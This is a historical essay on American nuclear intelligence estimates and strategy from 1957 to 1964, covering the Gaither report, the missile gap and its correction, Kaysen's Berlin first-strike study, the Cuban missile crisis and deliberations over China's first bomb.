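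Later writers disagree about how much the report changed. The Joint Committee found little immediate effect beyond a slight rise in defence spending, and thought John F. Kennedy's administration had carried out more of the proposals. The publisher's description of Snead's *The Gaither Committee, Eisenhower, and the Cold War* (1998) credits the panel with increases in spending and a "blueprint" for the Cold War. Both views may be right, since the panel had little effect on Eisenhower's budget but gave his critics a detailed programme. Halperin (1961), in *The Gaither Committee and the Policy Process*, notes that the Joint Chiefs and the Council had often discussed most of the panel's proposals before it reported.

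### Striking first

Some panel members visited SAC's headquarters in September 1957. Sprague recalled that General Curtis LeMay, who had built up the force, showed them a map of its bases that showed how long each had taken to launch its aircraft in a recent exercise. Sprague concluded that if the first warning came from radar, no SAC bomber would get away before Soviet bombers arrived.

LeMay was not worried. By Sprague's account, LeMay took him to another room, where messages were coming in from American aircraft flying around and over the Soviet Union. LeMay said he would know if Soviet bombers were massing for an attack, and would destroy them before they took off. Sprague objected that this was not national policy. "No it's not national policy, but it's my policy," LeMay replied. He was describing a preemptive attack, not a preventive one. Sprague was amazed but relieved, because he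 thought the American bombers had no other protection. He did not report the remark in Washington.

The story rests on Sprague's memory, nearly thirty years later. According to Sprague's interviewer, Wiesner remembered LeMay saying only that his job was to make it possible for the president to change his mind. Sprague replied that Wiesner had not been in the room. But Sprague's memory was unreliable on other points. He recalled Eisenhower making no comment at the Council meeting on 7 November, and the private briefing afterwards ending in an awkward silence. The State Department minutes show that Eisenhower spoke at length in the meeting, and that at the briefing Dulles asked a question and Eisenhower thanked his visitors. Sprague was certain that Eisenhower had no secret policy of striking first.

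The panel's report discussed American vulnerability and did not recommend an American first strike. But in December 1957 the New York Times columnist Arthur Krock inferred from what he knew of the report that it did, and speculated that this was why it was secret. He withdrew the claim two days later. In a March 1958 letter to Eisenhower, cited by Halperin, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, complained that American commentators were discussing a proposal for "preventive war" in the Gaither Report.

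### How a commission can create alarm

When the government published the report, Gwertzman (1973) observed in *Secret 1957 Study Released by U.S* that it had contributed to the belief in a missile gap. This could have happened even if everyone on the panel was honest.

The process began when the panel's remit widened from shelters to the whole strategic balance. A study of shelters alone would have compared costs and casualties under various attacks. To assess the whole balance, the panel also needed a view of what the Soviet Union would build and what it wanted. Its members wrote that they had found no evidence against the conclusion that Soviet intentions were expansionist. That put the burden of proof on anyone who thought Soviet intentions were less threatening, and hardly anything known about a closed society could have met it.

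The panel then combined four pessimistic assumptions: SAC would be off alert in a time of low tension, the United States would get no advance warning, the Soviet Union would have enough missiles by 1959, and those missiles would work. Each was possible, but if each had an even chance and they were independent, the chance of all four holding would be one in sixteen. Planners may reasonably prepare for such a case because the damage would be so great, but it is a mistake to treat it as the likely situation in 1959. The panel wrote "may" and "could", but the only timetable it gave was the pessimistic one. War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, criticises the panel for concentrating almost exclusively on a nuclear attack on the United States.

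The forecast needed to be checked against better intelligence, but the deadline made delay look reckless. If SAC might be helpless by 1959, the government could not spend two years collecting that intelligence before deciding what to build. Eisenhower's own estimate of five years would have allowed time for it.

Most people could not see the evidence, so they relied on the panel's prestige instead. Lovett told the Council that the members had reached their conclusions against their own inclinations, which made the conclusions more persuasive. McCloy was more candid, admitting that he had never visited SAC's headquarters and was taking other people's word that it was vulnerable. The panel's distinguished members had not all reached their judgements independently, so it had done less checking than its roster might suggest. Wohlstetter's study of bomber bases had strongly influenced its proposals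 on SAC, and Halperin traces much of its thinking on civil defence to Herman Kahn, also of RAND.

On 7 November Eisenhower remarked that it would be interesting to see how long the Gaither report stayed secret. Details appeared in the press within weeks, and on 20 December Chalmers Roberts published a long account in the Washington Post. Sprague blamed the leaks on his co-director, William Foster, and Nitze, who had feared that Eisenhower would ignore the report. Halperin thinks that some came from within the administration. A senator who knew the report's contents vouched for Roberts's article, but Eisenhower refused to publish the text, so readers could not examine the panel's assumptions. Eisenhower could not fully rebut the report without revealing the U-2 flights. In January 1958 Vice President Richard Nixon told the National Security Council that publishing the recommendations would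 do little harm, since most were already in the newspapers. He thought the timetable was too dangerous to release because of its effect on allies and other countries.

Later panels could set off the same process. Team B, a group of outsiders who reassessed Soviet strategy for the CIA, did so in 1976.

### What the panel got right

The vulnerability of the bomber bases was real. On 6 November Sprague told the secretary of the Air Force, James Douglas, that SAC could not retaliate after a surprise attack if it had only radar warning. Douglas replied that at least 168 bombers would survive. Sprague answered that they would leave with skeleton crews, too little fuel and no bombs. LeMay, who was present, said Sprague was correct. This account too is Sprague's recollection, but it agrees with the minutes of his private briefing to Eisenhower, in which he said that relatively few bombers could have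 taken off in time on a recent date and that SAC had already begun to improve.

Dispersal, better radar and an alert force were sensible measures even if the missile forecast was wrong. They protected the bombers from Soviet aircraft as well as missiles, and they made a surprise attack less attractive without aiming more weapons at the Soviet Union. Polaris submarines had a similar advantage because they were hard to find. The case for 600 ICBMs was weaker because it depended much more on how many missiles the Soviet Union would build.

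Sprague claimed that SAC had a third of its aircraft in the air around the clock within a week of the briefing. He also said that SAC needed nine months before it could get more than 168 bombers off the ground in time. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a third of SAC's bombers would have been several hundred. The nine-month account is more plausible.

The panel also had reason to distrust reassuring estimates. In 1949 the CIA had expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came, and in the autumn of 1957 nobody in Washington could rule out rapid production of Soviet ICBMs. Better protection for bombers may have made an attack less likely, so the absence of one does not show that the panel was wrong. But that protection does not explain why the Soviet Union had so few missiles in 1959. Sprague maintained in 1986 that the intelligence had been good enough, because the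 panel had cared mainly about total Soviet military spending and had judged that correctly. Even if the panel was right about spending, it could not have worked out from the total how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have by 1959.

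## 1958–1961: The missile gap and how it was disproved

Between late 1957 and 1961, most American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to gain a large lead in ICBMs, and many politicians treated this "missile gap" as a fact. The Gaither panel had assumed a similar lead when it warned that Soviet missiles might destroy SAC's bombers in 1959. The lead never existed, and in 1961 the Soviet Union had four operational ICBM launchers, while the United States had about forty operational ICBMs.

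### The estimates

In a special estimate of December 1957, two months after Sputnik, the CIA (1957) and the other intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have its first ten ICBMs ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought it could have 100 about a year later, and 500 within two or at most three years of the first ten. CIA's *Recent National Intelligence Estimates on Soviet ICBM Capabilities* (1959) traces the revisions of 1958. The last column of the table shows the actual number of Soviet launchers, according to Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the episode.

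| Date of estimate | Projected for | Main projection | Dissents | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | mid-1960 to mid-1962 | 500 | | 4 in mid-1960, 38 in mid-1962 |
| May 1958 | 1961, or 1962 at the latest | 500 | | 4 in mid-1961, 38 in mid-1962 |
| November 1958 | probably 1962 | 500 | | 38 in mid-1962 |
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 | | 4 |
| February 1960 | mid-1963 | 350–450 | Air Force 640 | 91 |
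| August 1960 | mid-1961 | 150 | Army and Navy 50, Air Force 200 | 4 |
| August 1960 | mid-1963 | 400 | Army and Navy 200, Air Force 700 | 91 |
| June 1961 | mid-1961 | 50–100 | Army and Navy "a few", Air Force at least 120 | 4 |
| June 1961 | mid-1963 | 150–300 | Army and Navy 100–200, Air Force 550 | 91 |
| September 1961 | the present | 10–25 | Air Force about 50 | 4 in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | mid-1963 | 75–125 | Air Force 250 | 91 |

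The early and late figures measure different things. In 1957 and 1958 the agencies estimated how fast the Soviet Union could build missiles if it tried. From February 1960 they estimated how many it would probably build, counting missiles on launchers. By then they had learned how much time and equipment it took to make a missile ready to fire.

### How analysts reached their numbers

In December 1957 US intelligence agencies knew of four launches from the new Soviet test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, two of which had put satellites into orbit. They also knew that Soviet engineers had fired at least 300 shorter-range missiles since 1953. The agencies concluded that the Soviet Union was giving its ICBM extremely high priority and might already be running a crash programme.

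In its 1959 memorandum, the CIA explained that it had no evidence of Soviet intentions, so it had arbitrarily chosen 100 and 500 missiles as yardsticks for the pace of a build-up. The journalist Fred Kaplan gives a less flattering explanation of the 500 figure in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint. He writes that Air Force analysts had earlier projected about 500 Soviet bombers, and when that forecast collapsed, they applied the same number to missiles. Either way, people soon treated the figure as a forecast.

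Analysts then tried to work out how many missiles Soviet factories could produce. They estimated the floor space of missile plants, partly from U-2 photographs, and assumed that managers used it efficiently. They also assumed that output would follow a "learning curve", rising as workers gained experience, as it had at American aircraft companies, and that more plants would open later. In the February 1960 estimate, the low projection matched the output of one plant and the high projection matched the output of two.

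As with the bombers, the agencies also had to guess how much of that capacity Soviet leaders wanted to use. They calculated how many missiles an attack on American bomber bases would need, and asked whether Soviet leaders would pay for them. According to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, the text of the February 1960 estimate, the Soviet Union would need 400 to 500 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961 to be very confident of severely damaging SAC's bases. Only a crash programme could produce so many, and the agencies saw no sign of one. They settled on an estimate of 140 to 200, which they thought would fit a Soviet wish for a substantial deterrent and a force able to strike preemptively.

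Six months later, the agencies admitted that this reasoning was weak. In their August 1960 estimate, published by the State Department as *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, they wrote that they had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviets were producing missiles and could not identify any operational launch site outside the test range. Their calculations of what an attack would require varied too much to show what Soviet leaders were aiming for.

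The best direct evidence was the number of flight tests, which the United States could detect with radar in Turkey and other sensors. The Soviet Union had test-fired ten ICBMs by November 1958. The Hyland panel, a group of missile experts who advised the CIA, expected 20 to 30 more tests by the following July, but by late August there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the programme was "deliberate", not a crash effort.

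Analysts disagreed about why Soviet missile tests had paused for so long. Garthoff explains in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that the CIA, the Army and the Navy suspected engineering problems, while Air Force analysts thought the missile worked so well that it needed no more tests and was already entering service. The CIA, the Army and the Navy were right. The missile, known in the West as the SS-6, weighed about 250 tons and used super-cooled fuel that could not stay in its tanks for long. It was a good space rocket but a clumsy weapon, and in about 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for something better.

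Garthoff also blames analysts' habit of leaning towards the worst plausible case. They believed that underestimating Soviet forces could lead to defeat, while overestimating them would only lead to unnecessary defense spending. They rarely considered that Soviet leaders might respond to what the United States built in the meantime.

### The dissents

By August 1960 the agencies disagreed so much that their joint estimate carried 36 dissenting footnotes. The Air Force's intelligence chief argued that Soviet leaders would never be content with deterrence and wanted enough superiority to impose their will on the United States, so his figures for later years were the highest. The Army's intelligence chief thought his colleagues were ignoring their best evidence, which was that years of searching had turned up no deployed missiles. He wrote that dismissing this as insufficient led to "unrealistic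 over-estimation". Navy analysts doubted that the Soviet Union had even ten missiles ready.

Each service's view favored its own budget. A large Soviet missile force would justify more American bombers and missiles, which belonged mainly to the Air Force, while a small one would leave more money for the Army and Navy. Kaplan writes that few people in the CIA or the Air Force took the low figures seriously, both because of this budgetary interest and because Navy intelligence had refused for years to believe in the Soviet atomic bomb.

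But self-interest cannot explain the whole error. The CIA did not buy missiles, yet its figure for mid-1961 was nearly forty times too high. The Army and Navy, which did have something to gain, came closest, though even they expected about 50 launchers. British analysts estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately from very similar raw intelligence, so the American conclusion was not the only one the evidence allowed.

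Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on Soviet missiles, asked American contractors what it took to put ICBMs into service. Inlow calculated that a force of 500 might need up to half a million construction workers, whose activity should have been visible almost everywhere. In the spring of 1960 a joint working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations and could confirm only one, the test range at Tyuratam. The Air Force replied, correctly, that large parts of the Soviet Union were still unphotographed.

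### Khrushchev's bluff

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. In November 1958 his government claimed to have begun serial production, and in February 1959 he said that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles".

Weapons and Warfare describes Khrushchev's missile claims as a bluff to hide Soviet military inferiority. Bluffing made sense for a country in a window of vulnerability. The United States had far more bombers, and Soviet engineers would not have a practical ICBM before about 1962. If Americans believed the missiles already existed, they would be less likely to exploit their advantage and might make concessions. CIA director Allen Dulles thought Khrushchev hoped to win the Cold War without fighting.

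The bluff worked partly because earlier Soviet claims had been true. The CIA had noted in 1957 that such claims usually reflected real performance, and Sputnik seemed to confirm this. In June 1959, CIA analysts accepted Khrushchev's claim that missiles were being mass-produced.

The bluff was also dangerous, because it gave the United States a reason to build more missiles and extend its lead, even though Khrushchev may have wanted time to catch up.

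### The gap in American politics

Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat who had been secretary of the Air Force and wanted to be president, led the attack on Eisenhower. His main informant was Thomas Lanphier, a former Air Force officer who worked for Convair, the maker of the Atlas ICBM. In August 1958 the two men told Dulles that CIA staff were hiding Soviet missile tests from him. An Air Force colonel investigated and found only the six ICBM tests the CIA already knew about. Lanphier's sources had most likely counted tests of shorter-range missiles. Lanphier knew that Convair needed at least twenty tests before it could call a missile reliable, so he concluded that the CIA's count was too low, though the count could also have meant that the forecast of Soviet ICBMs was too high.

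In 1959 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy told Congress that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap, explaining that intelligence agencies were now judging what Soviet leaders intended to do rather than what they could do. Critics thought the change of method looked convenient in an election year. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader and another presidential hopeful, called CIA director Allen Dulles to a closed hearing on 29 January and demanded to know why the method had changed. Dulles answered that better evidence had helped the agency understand Soviet decisions, but he did not persuade the senators.

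Outsiders had little chance of checking any of this. Most Democrats heard only the Air Force's figures, as did the strategists at RAND, who had stopped receiving the full estimates after 1958. Wohlstetter's January 1959 article, *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, brought his argument about SAC's vulnerability to a wider public. The argument was better than a simple count of missiles, but it still depended on how many the Soviet Union had. Some RAND analysts tested their conclusions against attacks with 150 to 250 missiles and thought they were being cautious. They did not know that the Army and Navy expected the Soviet Union to have only about 50 in mid-1961.

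John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a major issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. A veteran of the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, recalled press reports that the Soviet Union had hundreds of operational launchers and the United States had none. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the issue influenced the election result. That is plausible, but the vote was so close that almost any issue could have decided it.

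### What Eisenhower knew and could not say

Eisenhower had good reason to doubt the missile gap, though he could not be certain. In 1958 he asked his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had become of the bomber gap. Goodpaster reported that the forecast had rested on assumptions about factories, including a second bomber plant that did not exist. Eisenhower also knew about the U-2 flights and the radar in Turkey. When Symington brought him a letter about the missile gap in August 1958, Eisenhower replied that the senator's sources could not know everything senior officials knew, but he did not explain what he meant.

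Keeping the flights secret protected the programme and spared Khrushchev a public humiliation, but it meant Eisenhower had to ask the public to trust him. He also limited what he could learn by stopping U-2 flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, because of Soviet protests and hopes for an arms agreement. In January 1961, after Kennedy had won the election, Eisenhower said in his last State of the Union address that the missile gap showed "every sign" of being a fiction like the bomber gap.

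### How the gap closed

The U-2 took excellent photographs of the test ranges but could not show that missiles were absent elsewhere. Howard Stoertz, who worked on the estimates at the CIA, explained in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986) that the Soviet Union covered about eight time zones and had a huge transport network, while an aircraft could photograph only narrow strips of the country. On 1 May 1960 Soviet air defences shot down a U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers, which ended the flights. His route would have taken him over Plesetsk, in northern Russia, and Yur'ya, where crews were building launch sites.

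Satellites could cover far more territory than the U-2. In August 1960, after more than a dozen failed attempts, a secret American satellite called Corona returned 20 pounds of film. That mission yielded more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's, and the first film showed nothing definite about ICBMs. A second mission in December photographed a launch site. By the summer of 1961, better film showed that many suspected sites had no missiles and others were still under construction.

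In October 1960 a new ICBM, later called the SS-7, exploded on its launch pad at Tyuratam. The blast killed the commander of the Soviet missile forces, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, and many others. Moscow said he had died in an air crash, but American analysts noticed unusual flights to the test range and a three-month halt in launches. They gradually realised that the Soviet Union was developing a replacement for the SS-6. This gave them an explanation, other than concealment, for why they had not found the missiles they expected.

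Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, provided another. He first met British and American officers in April 1961, and in a report of 16 May he called the missile gap a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted people to believe in a huge ICBM programme that hardly existed, although the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. Weapons and Warfare notes that officials were still unsure of Penkovsky and that his account clashed with what they expected. The June 1961 estimate was therefore only a partial correction. It left open whether so few missiles had been found because coverage was poor or because there were few to find.

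The agencies settled the question on 21 September 1961, when a new estimate, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, put Soviet strength at 10 to 25 ICBM launchers. The agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. The missiles were a grave threat to some American cities but only a limited threat to American nuclear forces. The Soviets did threaten Europe, with 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, about as many as the agencies had expected. Only the Air Force dissented on the number of ICBMs.

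### Four missiles or 10 to 25

Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who advised the government on nuclear war planning, recalled a different number in his 2017 memoir. He writes, as quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, that the 1961 estimate was that the Soviet Union had "exactly four ICBMs", all at Plesetsk, compared with about forty American ones.

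Ellsberg was right that the Soviet Union had four missiles at Plesetsk, but wrong that the estimate counted them. The low end of its range allowed for the possibility that the Soviet Union could fire only a token salvo from "a few launchers" at Tyuratam and one operational complex, "perhaps Plesetsk", while the high end allowed for sites not yet found. The estimate could not have included a count of exactly four at Plesetsk, because the CIA did not firmly identify it as an SS-6 site until 1962. The figure comes from the agency's later reconstruction of the Soviet programme. Ellsberg's ratio of ten to one is therefore accurate in hindsight, but officials in September 1961 could be sure only that the US lead was somewhere between less than two to one and four to one.

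### Gilpatric's speech

Some members of the Kennedy administration had doubted the gap almost since taking office. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that by February or March 1961 he and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had concluded that the gap favoured the United States. McNamara said so at an informal meeting with reporters, which embarrassed the White House. Gilpatric recalled that the United States was ahead on every measure, including the number of missiles. The June estimate could not yet support the claim about missiles, but the American lead in bombers and total explosive power was much clearer.

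The columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to spread the idea of a missile gap, reported the new figures in the Washington Post four days after the September estimate. On 21 October Gilpatric announced the correction in a speech to business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia. Kennedy and the State Department had approved the speech, according to Time's *Our Real Strength*. Realtime1960s' *Kennedy spokesman anyone who attacks U.S. will be destroyed* quotes Gilpatric as saying that Americans could see enough behind the Iron Curtain that they did not have to believe Soviet boasts, and that any attack that triggered an American nuclear response would be "an act of self-destruction".

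Gilpatric later said that the speech was meant partly for Soviet leaders, who were then challenging Western access to Berlin. They learned from it that the United States knew they had been bluffing about their missiles, which changed how both sides approached later crises.

### Needless or prudent?

Fear of a missile gap helped produce a large American build-up. After Sputnik, the government started or accelerated about a dozen programmes for nuclear attack. The largest new ICBM force was made up of Minuteman missiles, which used solid fuel and sat in protected silos. The United States eventually built 1,000 of them. The Gaither panel had proposed an initial force of only 600 ICBMs of all types, though Gresham, a military writer, notes that SAC's commander had pressed for 10,000.

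The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the rush to build ICBMs was unnecessary, because the Soviet Union had no lead to exploit. It adds that the rush hastened the day when a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. The first point is right about 1961. Even in the February 1960 estimate, a Soviet force of 400 to 500 ICBMs would still have faced retaliation from airborne bombers, submarines and aircraft carriers.

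But the Soviet Union had tested an ICBM first and was already working on better ones, so American restraint would not have prevented such missiles from being built. Submarines, alert bombers and a modest number of protected missiles were also worth having however many missiles the Soviets had, so the strongest argument against the build-up is that it was larger than necessary.

According to Weapons and Warfare, McNamara in 1967 defended the size of the American missile buildup as insurance. He said that the Soviet Union had few ICBMs when he took office but could have built many more, and that the United States did not know what Soviet leaders intended. This is a reasonable defence of decisions made in 1957 or 1958, when nobody could rule out rapid deployment. It is weaker for 1960, when the Army and Navy had given good reasons for lower estimates of Soviet missile numbers. If they were right,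 the Soviet Union could not seriously threaten SAC until about mid-1963, by which time the first Polaris submarines and Minutemen would be in service.

After September 1961 the defence is weaker still. The agencies still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs, and thought the Soviet Union could add 100 or possibly 150 launchers a year from about 1963. Starting from the highest projection for mid-1963, that would give 575 launchers by mid-1966. The agencies also expected to see construction on that scale before the missiles were ready. The United States could have built a smaller force and kept the option to expand it, although it would have had to trust that its factories could respond in time.

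Garthoff reports that the Soviet force levelled off at 209 launchers between 1963 and 1965, far below most forecasts. It then grew quickly and by 1971 had reached the 1,450 that the Air Force had predicted for 1966. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* acknowledges that analysts in the 1960s failed to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. McNamara could say that this growth justified building up American forces as insurance. But if Soviet leaders were trying to match the American force, that buildup had helped to cause the growth.

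## 1961–1969: Berlin, Cuba and the Chinese bomb

By the autumn of 1961 American leaders knew that the missile gap was in their favour. Real imbalances lay behind the main nuclear crises of the next eight years. The United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union, and both were far ahead of China, which was building its first bomb. American officials studied attacks that would have exploited these leads, and in 1969 Soviet officials hinted that they might attack China.

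### Berlin, 1961

West Berlin was a Western outpost deep inside East Germany. In June 1961 Khrushchev demanded a settlement by December that would make the city a neutral "free city", and in August the East Germans built the Berlin Wall. If the Soviet Union blocked access to West Berlin, American plans called for increasingly large ground attacks to restore it, then general nuclear war if Soviet forces defeated them all.

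The United States had a single plan for such a war, called SIOP-62. With an hour's warning, it could launch nearly 900 bombers and missiles carrying almost 1,500 weapons. With 28 hours, it could launch about 2,300 carrying 3,400. All would strike a single list of targets, which included Soviet and Chinese cities, whether or not China was in the war. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) puts the expected Chinese deaths at 104 million.

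Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on the White House staff, doubted that the defeat of three divisions in Germany would lead any president to order this. On 5 September, in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, Kaysen (1961) proposed planning a much smaller first strike on the Soviet forces that could reach the United States.

Kaysen counted 88 aiming points: 46 bomber bases, 26 staging bases in the north and 16 points at no more than eight ICBM sites. Strikes on the staging bases could wait an hour, which left 62 points for the first wave. About 21 of these were close enough to another target for one bomber to hit both, so 41 bombers would be enough. He allowed for losing a quarter on the way, which raised the number to 55. The bombers would cross the Soviet border in many places at low altitude, where radar was unlikely to detect them, and drop all the first wave's bombs within 15 minutes.

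| | Kaysen's raid | SIOP-62, full force |
|---|---|---|
| Aiming points | 88 | 1,077 |
| Bombers and missiles | 55 in the first wave | about 2,300 |
| Soviet deaths | 500,000 to 1 million | 54% of the population |
| American deaths | 5 to 13 million if a few megatons hit cities | at least 16 million |

Kaysen hoped to keep American deaths far lower. The United States would spare Soviet cities, hold most of its force in reserve and warn Khrushchev that it would strike the cities if he retaliated. But Kaysen admitted that nobody could know whether this would work, and that a few large bombs could virtually wipe out New York and Chicago.

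The raid also had to succeed almost everywhere at once. If each of the 88 points independently had a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed, four or five would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all of them would be about one in ninety. A single surviving bomber base might hold ten aircraft.

The plan was possible only because the Soviet Union had so few ICBMs. If the 1960 estimates had been right, 41 bombers would have been far too few. Even Kaysen assumed 52 Soviet ICBMs when he calculated possible damage to the United States, but the true number was four. Writers have also exaggerated the number of American ICBMs. The American Prospect (1994) gives a figure of 185, but Kaysen counted 79 ICBMs among 189 ballistic missiles of all kinds.

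According to *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr 2001), Kennedy received a summary of the study on 19 September and sent the military a list of questions, including whether a limited first strike was feasible. The next day he met General Thomas Power, the commander of SAC, who doubted the new, low estimates of Soviet missiles. Power advised striking first if nuclear war became inevitable and the United States had found the key targets. Kennedy did not comment, but asked how quickly the Soviet Union could launch. The answer was five to ten minutes for fuelled missiles with crews on alert, and up to three hours for missiles on routine standby.

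In October the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Lyman Lemnitzer, defended SIOP-62 and tacitly rejected Kaysen's alternative. He argued that American forces were too vulnerable for a more flexible plan, because weapons that might not survive an attack had to be used quickly. Khrushchev dropped his deadline on 17 October, so Kennedy never had to choose. Burr concludes that Kennedy knew of the first-strike idea but was more interested in avoiding nuclear war.

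Kaysen's strike would have followed a defeat in a war that had already begun in Europe. He did not argue that the United States should start a preventive war before its lead disappeared. But his study shows how correcting a mistaken belief that one is behind can open a window of opportunity. The American advantage had existed for years, but officials could plan to use it only once they knew how few missiles they would have to destroy.

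### Cuba, 1962

The correction also changed the Soviet position, because Gilpatric's speech in October 1961 had exposed Khrushchev's bluff. In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba.

The Soviet plan for Cuba called for 40 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles. In mid-1962 the Soviet Union had 38 ICBM launchers, so the deployment would have roughly doubled the number of Soviet land-based missiles able to hit the United States. It was also a quick remedy, because the Soviet Union's existing shorter-range missiles could reach American cities from Cuba.

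Schwarz (2013), in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, adds that American superiority, together with the Jupiter missiles that the United States was placing near Soviet territory, led Moscow to suspect that Washington found a first strike attractive. In February 1961 Senator Albert Gore Sr. called the Jupiters a "provocation" and wondered how Americans would react to Soviet missiles in Cuba. Schwarz thinks the Soviet suspicion was justified because the Kennedy administration had "strongly considered" a first strike over Berlin. That phrase is too strong for a contingency study that the Joint Chiefs turned aside. The study was also secret, so it can show that Soviet fears were reasonable but not that it caused them.

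The other explanation is that Khrushchev wanted to protect Cuba, a new communist ally. The United States had sponsored the failed invasion at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, and in November Kennedy approved a covert campaign to overthrow Fidel Castro. Along with the missiles, the Soviet Union sent more than 40,000 troops and short-range nuclear weapons that could strike a landing force but could not reach American cities. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove the Jupiters from Turkey.

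The timing cannot show whether Khrushchev meant to defend Cuba or to offset Soviet inferiority, because Gilpatric's speech and the covert campaign came within weeks of each other. The weapons he chose are better evidence. Troops and short-range nuclear weapons suited the defense of an island. Forty launchers aimed at the United States were more than that required, though they might also have deterred an invasion. Khrushchev most likely had both aims, as he wrote in his memoirs. The danger to Cuba explains why he sent forces there, and Soviet inferiority explains why they included so many longer-range missiles. Berlin may also have mattered. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a survey of recent scholarship, notes that the 1961 confrontation there shaped how both leaders approached the crisis.

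When a U-2 photographed the missile sites in October 1962, Kennedy faced a short window of his own, because the missiles would soon be ready to fire. The Joint Chiefs wanted to bomb them first, but the Air Force could not promise to destroy them all, and Kennedy feared Soviet retaliation, especially against Berlin. He chose a naval blockade, which gave Khrushchev time to back down.

The Cuban case therefore partly supports the idea that exposing a false gap can create a window. The speech took away the bluff that had partly protected the Soviet Union and gave Khrushchev a reason to look for a quick substitute, even though it did not make the country any weaker.

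### The Chinese bomb, 1961–1964

In 1961 the United States had more than 20,000 nuclear weapons and China had none, so no Chinese programme could soon threaten American superiority. American officials feared instead that a Chinese bomb would leave the United States unable to fight in Asia without risking a nuclear reply. They also expected China's neighbours to become more accommodating towards Beijing, and thought that India and Japan might build bombs in response.

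Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, show that Kennedy took the prospect of a Chinese bomb very seriously. In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, told the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable". William Foster, who had helped lead the Gaither study and now ran the government's arms control agency, recalled Kennedy musing about an "anonymous airplane" that could destroy the Chinese plants. Bundy later dismissed all this as talk, but the documents record a good deal of planning.

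In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed ways to make China accept a test ban, from propaganda to a nuclear attack on a single target. General LeMay, a hawk who was then acting chairman, signed a covering note that described overt force as "unrealistic". China might break any promise it made under duress, and it might retaliate. He thought Soviet cooperation could make the difference between escalation and a quick Chinese surrender.

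Kennedy hoped for that cooperation because China and the Soviet Union had quarrelled and Moscow had stopped helping the Chinese programme. In July 1963 he told his envoy, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested, and said that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained", since those without such weapons shouted loudest. Plotting with Washington against another communist state would almost certainly have damaged his standing in the communist world.

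American planning continued without him. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for a conventional air attack, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack. Taiwan's government offered commandos, but Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to the plant at Baotou without being shot down, and said he wanted no repeat of the Bay of Pigs.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the best case for waiting. In an October 1963 study, he argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because American forces could devastate China but China could not do the same to the United States. He thought China's leaders would probably use the bomb to deter an attack. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, Johnson accepted that the bomb would have "direct military value" to China for that purpose.

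In April 1964 Johnson thought the attack would remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb but delay the Chinese bomb by only four or five years. He also warned that the United States might not know all the targets, and that China would probably rebuild underground and might attack Taiwan or American bases. George Rathjens, an arms control official, later objected that Johnson had underrated the danger of a Chinese bomb. He argued that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than a similar loss would hurt China.

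On 15 September 1964 Lyndon Johnson, president since Kennedy's assassination, agreed with his advisers that it was better to let China test a bomb than to launch an "unprovoked unilateral" American attack. They did not rule out attacking if war broke out for other reasons, or acting jointly with Moscow. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Bundy that a Chinese bomb would not matter to either superpower. Johnson was also running for re-election as the peace candidate and wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. Burr and Richelson do not think he decided against an attack only because of the election.

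China tested its bomb on 16 October. The intelligence behind the attack plans was badly wrong. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) describes a warning in an Air Force paper that China might test as early as late 1961. By August 1964 CIA analysts had made the opposite mistake and expected no test before 1965. They assumed that the bomb would use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou, but there was no such reactor. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that they thought was behind schedule. A raid on Baotou alone would have left the Lanzhou plant untouched.

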